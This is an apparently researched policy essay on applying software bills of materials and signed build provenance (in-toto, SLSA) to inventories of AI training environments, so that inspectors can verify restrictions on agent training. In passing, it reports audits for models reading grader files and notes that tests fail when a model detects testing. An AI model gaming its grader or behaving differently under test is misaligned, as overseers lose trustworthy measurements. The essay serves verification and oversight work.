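# Software bills of materials and signed provenance as models for inventories of AI training environments

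## What an environment inventory is and whom it has to convince

An environment inventory lists every reinforcement-learning environment that a developer used to train an AI model, with a separate entry for each version. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The environment consists of the tasks, the tools the model may use, the sandbox (an isolated computer for it to work on) and the grader, which may be code or another AI model.

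The idea of such a list comes from ordinary software, whose makers draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, treats the SBOM as a basic part of software security. Some makers also sign records of how they built a program, using frameworks such as in-toto and SLSA. An environment inventory would apply both practices to the training of AI models. Its most demanding reader would be an inspector who wants to know what kind of AI a company has built and has no particular reason to trust the company's account.

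### One attempt at a coding task

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained an open model, in enough detail to follow a single attempt at a task. In one environment, the model receives a copy of a GitHub project inside a sandbox, along with an issue to fix. It can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns. When the model submits its work, the environment runs the project's tests and checks whether the right ones have gone from failing to passing, and the reward depends on the result. The record of the attempt is called a rollout.

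A program called the trainer then uses a batch of scored rollouts to update the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The new weights go back to the machines that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Every so often the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The finished model is in effect the last checkpoint the developer chose to keep.

An environment in this system is an installable package of Python code. It contains a dataset of tasks, a procedure for running an attempt and one or more functions that compute the reward. Changing any of these changes what the model learns to do, even if the package keeps its name. For example, cutting the limit from 200 turns to five would greatly change what a model learns from the environment above. The grader can also depend on things outside the package. In the INTELLECT-3 mathematics environment,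 a second AI model re-examines the answers that a rule-based checker has marked wrong. An inventory that listed only "the mathematics environment" would omit all of these details.

INTELLECT-3 was trained on a handful of environments, some of them large. The two for software engineering drew on more than 20,000 prepared sandbox images. Other runs use far more environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of training across 147 environments, carried out every one to three days and covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each. The audits checked, among other things, for attempts in which the model had read the grader's files. A developer who repairs an environment after such an audit creates a new version partway through the run, and the inventory needs an entry for each version.

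### Why an inspector would ask about environments

A tool-only rule would let developers build AI tools but not general autonomous agents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for such a limit in his book-length essay *Keep The Future Human*, whose chapter "Engineering the future" sets out what would remain legal. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. A bidding bot acts alone but is neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is extremely capable, but only within one game. A general system that only answers questions can be very useful without acting on its own. All of these count as "Tool AI" provided that people stay in control, which for Aguirre means that humans remain closely involved in the important decisions and that any autonomous action has a guaranteed limit on its scope.

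An inspector cannot tell from a model's weights how autonomous it is. The inspector can test the model, but Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the field lacks tests that remain reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. This is a reason to examine how the developer trained the model as well as how it behaves in tests.

The environments are informative because they determine which behaviour earned reward. INTELLECT-3, for example, had two different kinds of programming environment. One set a Python problem and ran up to 15 tests on the model's single answer. The other was the 200-turn task already described, in which the model explores a project and chooses what to try and when to stop. A summary would list both as "coding", but only the second trains sustained independent action. If a company says that it has built an assistant for reading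 X-rays, and its inventory contains hundreds of environments of the second kind, an inspector would have good reason to ask why the assistant needed that training.

The answer might be innocent, and a reassuring inventory might also mislead, because the list is only one piece of evidence about what the company built. Before reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating recorded examples, and part of that stage aimed at tool use over long tasks. A list of reinforcement-learning environments would omit this stage. INTELLECT-3 also started from GLM-4.5-Air, another company's base model with its own training history. And a developer can make a fairly passive model act autonomously after training by placing it in software that keeps prompting it and carries out its commands. Aguirre's requirement of human control depends heavily on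 that software, which an environment inventory doesn't describe. An inspector would also need tests of the finished system, and probably access to code and staff.

### Digests and signatures

An inventory would identify the exact version of a file by its digest, a short, fixed-length output that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file. Suppose a grader's settings file contains a single character, the number of tests an attempt must pass. If the character is 1, the common hash function SHA-256 gives a 64-character digest beginning 6b86b273. If someone changes the 1 to a 2, the digest begins d4735e3a. SHA-256 works on files of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. An inspector who holds the digest can therefore check later whether a file is the one the developer listed.

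A company can also hand over a digest without handing over the environment. This protection is weaker for small or predictable files. Anyone who knows that the settings file holds one digit can hash all ten possible digits and see which hash matches the digest.

A digital signature addresses the separate problem of establishing who made a statement. The developer keeps a private key secret and can give the matching public key to anyone. Suppose it signs the statement "Run 12 used the environment with digest 6b86b273…" with the private key. An inspector with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. If an intruder alters the digest afterwards, the check fails.

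Now suppose that Run 12 really used the version with the 2 in it. The developer signs the same sentence, and the check still succeeds, because nothing in the mathematics connects the sentence to what happened on the company's computers. In its guidance on SBOMs for AI, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) says only that the signature element gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards, not that the information is true.

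### Accuracy, binding and completeness

An inspector with a validly signed inventory still has to establish three things. Suppose the inventory lists environments A, B and C and comes with a checkpoint.

An inventory is *accurate* if its entries are true. It is inaccurate if it lists B but the run never used B, or if the entry for C describes a short quiz when the digest belongs to a 200-turn task. Even an honest developer has to decide what counts as "used". The INTELLECT-3 software discards rollouts on tasks that the model always solves or always fails, and it can run evaluations during training on the same machines, with the same environment code. So a model can spend a lot of time in an environment that never affects its weights. A useful entry would record training and evaluation use separately.

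*Binding* is whether the entries are tied to this run and this checkpoint. A developer could train a harmless model on A, B and C, keep an accurate inventory, and present it with the weights of another model. Every entry would be true, but of a different run from the one being inspected. Binding can be difficult even when the developer is honest. The INTELLECT-3 system sends out new weights while rollouts are still under way, so one rollout may come from several successive versions of the model. It therefore makes more sense to tie the inventory to the run and its sequence of checkpoints than to a single set of weights.

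*Completeness* is whether anything is missing. If the developer also trained on environment D and left it out, every entry on the inspector's list is still true and still belongs to the right run. The developer might leave out one environment or a whole stretch of training.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide these requirements slightly differently. They want declarations about AI computing to be correct and complete, and their definition of correctness covers both accuracy and binding, because it includes whether the developer really produced the declared model in the declared way. For an inventory, it helps to keep accuracy and binding separate because they require different evidence. An inspector can establish what environment C contains by opening the archived file and recomputing its digest, but needs evidence about the computation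 to establish whether C helped produce a particular checkpoint. Completeness is harder still to verify, because it is a claim about everything else the developer's chips might have been doing.

### When the producer is the suspect

In ordinary software, the producer is usually trusted. A company that publishes an SBOM wants its customers to know about vulnerable components, or at least gains little by lying about them. It worries about outsiders who might swap a package for a malicious copy, and perhaps about a rogue employee. The G7 guidance is consistent with this trust. It accepts that the author of an SBOM may also be the component's producer, and it tells the author to mark the version as unknown if the producer supplies no version number. This is sensible when the parties want the same thing.

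Under a tool-only rule, the developer holds the signing key, runs the computers, writes the training software and compiles the inventory, and it may also be the party that wants to hide an agent-training run. Baker and colleagues build their analysis on this assumption, with a "Prover" who tries to demonstrate compliance, perhaps falsely, and a "Verifier" who checks. The Prover may be a company or, under an international agreement, a government, in which case a foreign inspector cannot simply rely on the national regulator. They also observe that a rational cheat will attack whichever check is least likely to catch it, so strong binding does little good if the developer can easily leave an environment out of the inventory.

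The older assumption is easy to carry over by accident. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that trains small models on a managed platform and signs a record of each run. It offers only approved training workflows, because users who could run arbitrary code during training could bypass the signing or falsify the record. This is a reasonable defence against the platform's users, but a leading AI company generally controls the platform as well, so it would be both the user being restricted and the operator enforcing the restriction.

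A signature still has some value against a dishonest signer. It establishes what the company claimed and when an inspector received the claim, so the company cannot quietly revise its story once evidence turns up. The law can also punish someone for signing a false claim. As a model for signed declarations by AI companies, Scher points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which American chief executives personally certify financial reports and face criminal penalties for false ones. Scher thinks such declarations would be cheap to introduce but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. This seems right, because the threat of prison deters people who expect to be caught, and catching them requires evidence that the signer does not control.

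Most outside assessment of AI companies falls well short of that. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it relies mainly on public information and publicly accessible products, and when assessors see private material, the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

### What the law and existing proposals ask for

We know of no law, standard or published proposal that would require a developer to keep a signed inventory of its training environments. One may exist, given the number of AI bills and codes of practice in circulation in 2026. The closest texts we know of each cover part of such a requirement.

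Existing transparency laws require much less. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reviews the two best-known examples. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training data across twelve categories, and the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". Orr finds the early disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's, for instance, refers to publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. An inspector could not match such a summary to a training run, even if the company were honest. Yet even these limited requirements have met resistance. xAI says the California law forces it to reveal trade secrets, and is appealing against a court's refusal to block the law.

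The G7 guidance is more technically detailed and includes a digest of the model's weights or files, but it is voluntary. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes putting cryptographically bound references to datasets in the same document as the model and its software. The AIBoMGen prototype already signs digests of datasets, models and performance measurements.

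Proposals for policing a halt to advanced AI are closer in purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would restrict research leading towards superintelligence but not work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. This is similar to a tool-only rule. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify such restrictions includes inspecting the code for large training runs, logging and reviewing training data, and keeping a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's software. Together, these would make up much of an environment inventory. But reinforcement-learning environments appear in the catalogue only as valuable data that governments might want to keep from spreading.

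Adding environments to schemes designed for datasets is more than a small step. Senghaas and colleagues say that environments play the role in reinforcement learning that datasets play in earlier training, but a dataset is a fixed file, while an environment is a program that runs. One of the INTELLECT-3 environments, for example, has the model search the live web, where a page may change between attempts while the digest of the environment's code stays the same.

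## What a software bill of materials records

An AI training environment is a program, and software makers already have standard ways to list what a program contains. CISA describes a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a nested inventory, which lists a program's components, any components inside those, and so on. The links between components form a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one component to another means that the first needs the second to work.

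Take an invented program, ShiftPlanner, that a hospital uses to schedule its nurses. ShiftPlanner uses a library called WebFetch to download data, and WebFetch uses a library called CryptLib for encryption. CryptLib is a *transitive* dependency of ShiftPlanner, because ShiftPlanner needs it only by way of something else. In CycloneDX, one of the two common SBOM formats, part of the file might look like this, with the digest shortened:

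```json
{
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "cryptlib-1.3",
      "type": "library",
      "name": "CryptLib",
      "version": "1.3",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c41d0…" }]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "shiftplanner-2.1", "dependsOn": ["webfetch-4.0"] },
    { "ref": "webfetch-4.0", "dependsOn": ["cryptlib-1.3"] }
  ]
}
```

The first half identifies CryptLib and the second half records the arrows. If researchers find a flaw in CryptLib 1.3, the hospital can search its SBOMs for that entry and follow the arrows back to ShiftPlanner, even if nobody there has heard of CryptLib.

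The other common format is SPDX, short for System Package Data Exchange. Both formats now cover more than conventional programs. SPDX version 3.0.1 covers AI models and datasets (SPDX, 2024), and CycloneDX version 1.7 covers machine-learning models (Ecma International, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*, 2025).

### The minimum for ordinary software

The *2026 Minimum Elements* specifies which information an SBOM's author has to provide, while a format only provides places to put it. CISA and 17 partner agencies published it on 29 July 2026 to replace an American list from 2021. Nine of its 17 data fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author and date, and the other eight describe each component.

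The component's digest is one of the new fields. It changes whenever the component does, even if the producer forgets to update the version number. This would matter if a developer repaired a grader halfway through a training run without renaming it. But the agencies define the field as a hash of the "executable component artifact", which suits a library better than a list of tasks.

The author's signature is also new, as is a field called generation context, which records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build (the process that turns source code into a working program). An SBOM made from source code before the build reflects what the developer planned to include, and the build may then fetch a different version of some library. Similarly, an inventory copied from a training run's configuration file lists the environments the developer meant to use, while one that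 the training software writes during the run could list the environments it loaded.

The 2021 list asked only for top-level dependencies, so ShiftPlanner's SBOM could have stopped at WebFetch. The new guidance asks for all components, including transitive dependencies. With that coverage, CISA explains, recipients should be able to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. An inspector enforcing a tool-only rule would want to conclude in the same way that a run used no agent-training environments because the list contains none, but such conclusions are reliable only to the extent that the list is complete.

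The guidance also lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code, although it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. In the INTELLECT-3 software-engineering environment, the Python package is code, but the set of GitHub issues is data. A settings file that holds the turn limit, or a text file that holds the instructions for an AI grader, is arguably not code either. A developer could therefore follow the guidance fully and still omit most of what determines which behavior earns reward.

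If required information is missing, an SBOM's author should also state whether they don't know it or are withholding it, a distinction absent from the 2021 list. Recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. This rule is useful to an inspector because "withheld" shows where to press for information. However, it applies only to blank fields within an entry, such as an environment's digest, and doesn't require a developer to disclose that they left an environment off the list altogether.

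Each new version of a program should have a new SBOM. CISA acknowledges that this may be too much for cloud software, which can change so often that constant SBOMs would overwhelm both sender and recipient. It mentions snapshots through an automated interface as one remedy. A developer who audits 147 environments every few days, as in the Avalon-M1 work, and repairs the faulty ones would have much the same problem.

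The agencies place checking an SBOM's accuracy, coverage and completeness outside the scope of their guidance. They suggest that organizations who want to check use open-source repositories or binary analysis tools, which examine a finished program for components that the SBOM doesn't list. Such tools can work because a compiled program often contains recognizable pieces of its libraries. A model's weights don't contain pieces of its training environments in this way. Although a model may remember particular tasks, nobody can extract a list of its training environments from its weights. An inspector of environments therefore largely lacks this fallback and would have to find evidence somewhere other than in the finished model.

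The minimum elements are voluntary, and CISA states that they create no new requirements. Other rules can require an SBOM, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include one in their technical documentation.

### The G7 list for AI

The July guidance applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. For those, it refers readers to a separate list that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, presents the list as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI. It too is voluntary. Its 50 elements fall into seven clusters:

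| Cluster | What it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the SBOM, when and with what tool, and the author's signature |
| System-level properties | The AI system's components, data flows and intended application |
| Models | Each model's identity, digest, architecture, ancestry and training methods |
| Dataset properties | Each dataset's identity, digest, content, origin and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
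| Security properties | Safeguards, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | Security measurements and operating figures such as uptime |

The digests are a real advance on the vague summaries that transparency laws produce, because an inspector can check them against the files.

Reinforcement learning appears under an element called "Model training properties", which describes the techniques a developer used. The element can consist of just a link to documentation. The examples include Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), two common algorithms that use rewards to update the model's weights. PPO limits how much a single update can change the model's behavior. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

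The name of a training method doesn't identify the tasks a model was trained on. If a company used GRPO to train one model on single-answer Python problems and another on 200-turn software repairs, the two SBOMs would list the same training method.

No element in any of the seven clusters identifies a training environment or a grader, though some come close. If the company stored its tasks as a dataset, the dataset's digest would identify the exact version of the tasks, but not the grader, the tools or the sandbox. The element for software connected with a dataset covers software for creating and maintaining the data, such as labeling tools, and not software that sets a model to work on it. The infrastructure cluster covers delivering and running the finished system.

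The omission probably follows from the purpose of an SBOM, which is to describe a product to people who will use it and need to keep it secure. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate, and a finished model can operate without the environments that trained it. It can also operate without its training datasets, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group included those in its SBOM for AI. Since the group already covers some of what went into making the model, it has no obvious reason in principle to stop at datasets, and it describes its list as open to expansion.

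### Why the list has no entry for autonomy

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy or decision-making, which is close to what a tool-only rule addresses. The group was interested in security, since knowing how much a system can do by itself would help people judge how much damage it might cause if compromised. It thought autonomy might become more relevant as agents develop, but it decided against a separate element and noted that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

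SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, warning that features might still change. The draft includes *IsoAutomationLevel*, a scale that runs from 0, where an operator fully controls the system, to 6, labelled "autonomous". At level 5, the system can perform its entire mission without outside intervention. At level 6, it can also change its own goals or intended domain of use without external control.

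This scale would be a poor guide for a tool-only rule if an inspector took its labels at face value. An agent that spends 200 turns fixing a software issue is pursuing a goal that a person gave it, so it would reach level 5 at most, and an inspector who searched SBOMs for "autonomous" would miss nearly all the agents companies sell today. The level is also the developer's own description of the system, whereas an environment's digest at least identifies something an inspector can examine.

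Both formats are set to include more about agents. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists agentic AI security on the roadmap for the next release candidate. CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with approval by the standards body Ecma expected in December. The new version can record which tools an agent may call, where it needs human approval, and what people have observed it doing. These records would help an inspector check Aguirre's requirement of human control, but they cover the agent as deployed, not how the developer trained it.

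### Fitting an environment into the existing formats

Neither format has a type of entry for a training environment. CycloneDX version 1.7 recognizes 13 types of component, from firmware to cryptographic keys, and none of them is a task with a reward attached. A developer could still break an environment into parts and list each part under a type that exists. For the environments in INTELLECT-3, the result might look like this:

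| Part of the environment | Type in CycloneDX | Type in SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Python code that runs attempts and computes rewards | Library or application | Package |
| Set of tasks | Data | Dataset package |
| Sandbox image | Container | Package |
| AI model that re-examines answers | Machine-learning model | AI package |
| Settings file, such as one with a turn limit | File | File |

Each of these entries can include a digest. The live web search is harder to record because a developer could name the search service but would have no file to hash.

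The parts then need a link to the model. SPDX joins entries with named relationships, and its *RelationshipType* includes one called "trainedOn", which is intended for training datasets. The definitions of several other relationships restrict them to particular kinds of entry, but this one requires only that one element "has been trained on" another. So a developer could probably use "trainedOn" to link a model to an environment package without breaking the format. Another relationship, "testedOn", would separate environments used only for evaluation from those that changed the weights.

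CycloneDX is less precise on this point. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives an example in which a text-to-speech model points to its training data through a field called "datasets". According to documentation that the software project AppThreat generated from CycloneDX 1.6, this field covers data used to train *and* evaluate a model, so an inspector couldn't tell from the field alone whether a dataset was used for training, evaluation or both. The official example gives the dataset's version as "SNAPSHOT" and includes a web address but no digest, so the SBOM would look the same if someone changed the data at that address.

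A link from an environment to a model still doesn't identify the training run. SPDX's *Build* entry, which describes a single build of a piece of software, is the closest fit for that. It has fields for an identifier, start and end times, parameters and a digest of the configuration, and relationships connect the build to its inputs and outputs. A training run could be recorded as a build, with the exact environment versions as inputs and checkpoints as outputs. Most of these fields are optional, so whoever requires the inventory would have to make them mandatory. SPDX's *environment* field holds environment variables, which are settings of the computer session in which a build runs, not reinforcement learning environments. CycloneDX's counterpart to the build entry is called a formulation, and in the text-to-speech example the base model links to a separate formulation file.

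Less strictly defined fields could also hold this information. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* is free text, so a developer could describe every environment there, though the description would be hard to check with software. SPDX's *hyperparameter* field stores names and values for settings such as the learning rate, but a developer could also add an entry called "grader digest". CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* has standard keywords for training methods, such as "rlhf" for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but none for environments or graders. For anything the taxonomy doesn't cover, developers can use a placeholder and choose its name and meaning.

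This flexibility would be a problem for an inspector. One company might list a grader as a library and connect it to the model with "trainedOn", while another might record the same grader's digest as a hyperparameter under a name it invented. Software that looked for the first arrangement would find no grader in the second company's file, even though neither company had done anything wrong. A conformance check would not help, because the conditions for SPDX's *AI* profile concern only licenses, and a file can meet them without any information about how the developer trained the model. Before inspectors could compare inventories by machine, someone would have to settle on a schema for environments and make its fields compulsory.

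## How signed provenance works: in-toto, SLSA and transparency logs

A common schema would settle what an environment inventory must contain, but not who writes each entry, when they write it, or how an inspector can tell whether it has since been changed. Software makers address these questions with signed provenance. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) explain in the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* that an SBOM covers what is in a piece of software, while signed provenance also covers how it was made.

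The in-toto framework lets a user check a whole sequence of steps against a plan. SLSA grades how far a user can trust the record of a single build. Transparency logs make it hard to change or hide a signed record.

### Signing each step with in-toto

Three people might handle a release of ShiftPlanner, the invented nurse-scheduling program. Alice marks a version of the source code as ready for release, Bob's server builds it into a working program, and Clara packages the program for hospitals to install. If an intruder replaces the program after Bob's server builds it but before Clara packages it, Clara will sign the wrong program and her signature will still be valid.

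*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) sets out a way to close such gaps. Before any work starts, the project owner (Diana in this example) writes and signs a *layout*, a file that lists the permitted steps, the public keys of the people or machines allowed to perform each one, and rules about files. For the build step, Diana might name Bob's key, give the command he should run, and require his source file to match the one Alice released. The layout has an expiry date, after which an attacker can't pass off an old version of the software with its old layout.

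Each party then records its own step in a signed file called a *link*. The link from Bob's server might look like this, with the signature left out and the digests shortened:

```json
{
  "_type": "link",
  "name": "build",
  "command": ["make", "shiftplanner"],
  "materials": { "planner.c": { "sha256": "41ab77e0…" } },
  "products": { "shiftplanner": { "sha256": "c05d93f2…" } },
  "byproducts": { "return-value": 0 }
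}
```

The materials are the step's inputs, and the products are its outputs. A return value of 0 means the command finished without reporting an error.

A hospital receives the package together with the layout and all the links. Its software then does the following:

1. It checks Diana's signature on the layout and the expiry date.
2. For every step in the layout, it looks for enough links signed with the permitted keys.
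3. It compares digests between steps. The source file in Bob's materials must have the same digest as the one in Alice's products, and the program in Clara's materials must have the same digest as the one in Bob's products.
4. It carries out any further checks that Diana specified, such as unpacking the package to look for files that no step produced.

The third check fails if an intruder swapped the program on its way to Clara, and the second fails if somebody skipped the build step.

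Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend ending each step's rules with one that disallows every file not already mentioned. An inspector could use such a rule to test automatically against a list of approved environments. But the rule applies only to files that appear in a link, so if Bob's server used an extra file and left it out of the link, the hospital's software could not reject it.

### What in-toto assumes about the people who sign

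The paper considers attackers who alter files between steps, take over a step, skip steps, insert outdated components or give users a counterfeit product. It assumes that users have the project owner's genuine public key and that the attacker doesn't have the private one. The basic analysis also assumes that "there are no rogue developers wishing to subvert the supply chain".

Torres-Arias and colleagues then relax this last assumption by treating a rogue participant as equivalent to a stolen key. The possible damage depends on whose key it is. An attacker with Bob's key could sign for a malicious program. An attacker with the key for a testing step could claim that the software had passed tests that nobody ran. An attacker with Diana's key could write a new layout and so control the entire chain.

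The main defense is a threshold, which requires several parties to perform the same step and report the same result. "in-toto: Providing farm-to-table guarantees for bits and bytes" compared three real deployments of in-toto with 30 past attacks and estimated that the deployments would have stopped between 83% and 100% of the attacks. The deployment without thresholds did worst. These figures are retrospective estimates, not test results, but the reasoning behind thresholds is sound as long as the key holders are independent of one another.

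Under a tool-only rule, an AI company that trained a model on its own computers would ordinarily fill all the roles of Diana, Alice, Bob and Clara, and could meet any signature threshold by signing with several of its own keys. The paper's worst case, in which the attacker holds the project owner's key, would then be normal.

A regulator could improve on this by taking Diana's role and signing a layout of the steps that every training run must include. The company could then no longer leave a step out of the paperwork, but it would still write the links and could falsify them. The *in-toto security self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, acknowledges that the guarantees are "heavily dependent on the deployment's practices".

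### The fields of a build provenance statement

An in-toto link can describe almost any kind of step. SLSA (pronounced "salsa") is more specific, with requirements for how a system builds software and what it records. Version 1.2, released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), recommends an in-toto attestation as the record. An attestation is a signed statement that identifies an artifact by digest and makes claims about it, and it is more general than the original link.

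Suppose ShiftPlanner's makers stop using Bob's server and hire a hosted build service called BuildCo. The main fields of BuildCo's statement might be:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The output, with its digest | ShiftPlanner 2.1 package, `e81f6a27…` |
| Build type | The template for the build, which also determines how to read the parameters | BuildCo standard workflow, version 1 |
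| External parameters | The inputs that the customer chose | ShiftPlanner's source repository, release "v2.1" |
| Resolved dependencies | The files that the build fetched, ideally with digests | The exact source revision, WebFetch 4.0, a compiler |
| Builder identity | The platform that ran the build and vouches for the record | BuildCo's hosted service |

The external parameters record what the customer asked for, in this case "v2.1", a name that someone could later attach to different code. The resolved dependencies record what BuildCo actually fetched when it looked up that name. Similarly, an inventory copied from a configuration file records which environments were requested, while one that the training software writes as it loads each environment records what was actually loaded.

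SLSA defines the builder identity as representing everything that users must trust to run the build faithfully and record it correctly, including the hardware and the staff. Because anyone can write a builder's name in a provenance file, a verifier keeps its own list of the builders it accepts, with each one's signing key and the highest SLSA level at which it trusts that builder.

After checking the signature, the verifier confirms that the package's digest matches the one in the subject and that the other fields match its expectations. A hospital, for example, would expect the package to be built from the official ShiftPlanner repository and would reject one built from an altered copy. The hospital can take these expectations from the software's producer, but an inspector would have to derive them from the tool-only rule.

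Some fields that an inspector would want are optional, including the start and finish times and an identifier for the particular build, which would help the inspector find the platform's logs for a training run.

The subject also doesn't guarantee that the build produced the output it lists, because SLSA, at every level, lets the customer's own build process report the output's digest without requiring the platform to check it. According to the specification, this is not a problem because a build could always produce a given file by copying it from its inputs. That is right for ordinary software. If an attacker's build reports the digest of the genuine ShiftPlanner package, hospitals will reject the record because it names the wrong repository.

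The same allowance could let a company hide how it trained an AI agent. Suppose the company trains the agent in secret, then starts an official run on approved environments. The run's code discards the results, loads the secretly trained weights and saves them as the final checkpoint. The statement's subject, build type, external parameters and builder identity could all be true. The inspector would discover the substitution only by reading the training code or by spotting the weights file among the dependencies, if the statement listed it.

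### Who could still forge the record at each level

In SLSA's terms, BuildCo's customer is a *tenant*, who decides what to build and which commands to run. BuildCo's *control plane* starts each build on a separate machine or in a sealed-off part of one, and writes the provenance. The Build track's levels mainly measure how well the platform protects the provenance from the tenant.

| Build level | What it adds | Who could still forge the record |
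|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nobody needs to, since there is no required record |
| 1 | A record of how the platform built the software, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Anyone able to edit or replace the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | A tenant who attacks the platform, or the platform's own administrators |
| 3 | Strong isolation between builds, with the signing key out of reach of tenants' code | A tenant who finds a serious vulnerability, or the platform's own administrators |

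SLSA describes level 1 provenance as "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 1 is meant to catch mistakes, such as a release built from code that never reached the official repository. An honest AI developer could use a record at this level to check, for instance, which version of a grader it used last month, but an inspector could not rely on it.

At level 2, the signature makes any change to the record after the build detectable. Forging the record takes a deliberate attack, though according to the specification this may be easy. The level is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. Level 2 also lets the tenant write certain fields, including the resolved dependencies. In a training run, the environments would most naturally be listed as resolved dependencies, so a level 2 signature could cover a list that the training team wrote itself.

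Level 3 deals with attacks during the build. For example, one build might replace a standard tool on a shared machine with a malicious version, which the next build would then use while appearing normal. A level 3 platform therefore creates a fresh environment for every build and keeps simultaneous builds from affecting each other. The control plane must generate or verify every field in the provenance except the output's digest, and the list of external parameters must be complete.

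None of this protects the record from BuildCo itself. An administrator with access to the control plane could sign anything, and the specification warns that level 3 doesn't cover malicious insiders at the platform. The specification suggests asking the operator how many employees have privileged access and whether sensitive actions need two people's approval. The operator may publish its own answers or have an outside auditor certify them. The SLSA project is also drafting a Build Environment track, partly because today's platforms have limited ways to validate their components continuously.

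If an AI company is both tenant and operator, level 3 would still stop a rogue researcher from falsifying the record of a run. It would give much less assurance to an inspector who suspects management, unless someone outside the company operated the control plane and held the signing key.

### Dishonest producers and missing dependencies

The specification acknowledges the first of these gaps, stating that "SLSA does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software". SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders at an organization that the user already trusts. It offers no solution for dishonest producers of closed-source software, and the specification advises users to find another basis for trust, such as the producer's legal or reputational incentives. This exclusion would cover a company that set out to evade a tool-only rule.

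The list of resolved dependencies doesn't have to be complete either. SLSA's definition of the field reads, "Completeness is best effort, at least through SLSA Build L3". Level 3 is currently the highest Build level, so no level requires a full list. The specification gives the example of a build script that downloads a second script, which downloads an archive. Both downloads should appear in the list, but a statement that omits the archive can still qualify for level 3.

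A level 3 build may also use a remote service that the platform doesn't control. Similarly, a training run could send the model's attempts to an environment on another company's servers and receive rewards back. The provenance could meet every requirement without including a digest of that environment.

The first draft of SLSA had a stricter level 4, which required fixed versions of all dependencies, a complete list of them, and "hermetic" builds (roughly, builds with no network access). The project now treats these as ideas for a future level. They would suit an environment inventory much better than anything in version 1.2, but they would be hard to apply to some training. For example, the INTELLECT-3 environment in which the model searches the live web needs a network connection.

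SLSA explains the looser rule partly by a difference in purpose. The control plane is well placed to record the broad facts of a build, while an SBOM gives finer detail about components. Provenance and SBOMs can be used together, because provenance can describe how an SBOM was created. A training platform could likewise sign a statement whose subject is the inventory file, identifying the program that wrote it and the run in which it was written. An inspector could then examine that program to see whether it would have recorded every environment.

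### The Source track

A build record can be correct even if somebody tampered with the source code beforehand. Version 1.2 added a Source track for this problem, which covers how each revision of the code came to exist:

- **Level 1** requires a version control system, such as Git, that gives every revision a fixed identity.
- **Level 2** requires a continuous history that nobody can quietly rewrite, along with a signed record of who made each change and when.
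- **Level 3** requires the system to enforce the organization's own rules continuously, for example that every change must pass certain tests.
- **Level 4** requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

Much of an environment is code, so a developer could keep that code in a repository that meets these requirements. An inspector who found that a grader had changed halfway through a run could then look up who made the change, when they made it and who reviewed it. Level 2 requires the system to create its records at the time of the change, so they should be more reliable than an explanation the developer wrote after an inspector asked.

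However, the repository's owner decides what the code is for and how it may be changed. Two reviewers who work for the same company can approve a change that the company wants to conceal, and SLSA explicitly doesn't address collusion between trusted people. Owners may also remove material from the history for legal or privacy reasons without leaving a public record of what they removed. The requirements apply only from the revision at which the organization adopts them, so an inspector would learn little from them about older environments.

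### Signing with Sigstore

All of these signatures depend on someone keeping a private key safe. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lets developers sign their uploads with long-lasting keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few do, probably because looking after the keys is laborious and easy to get wrong.

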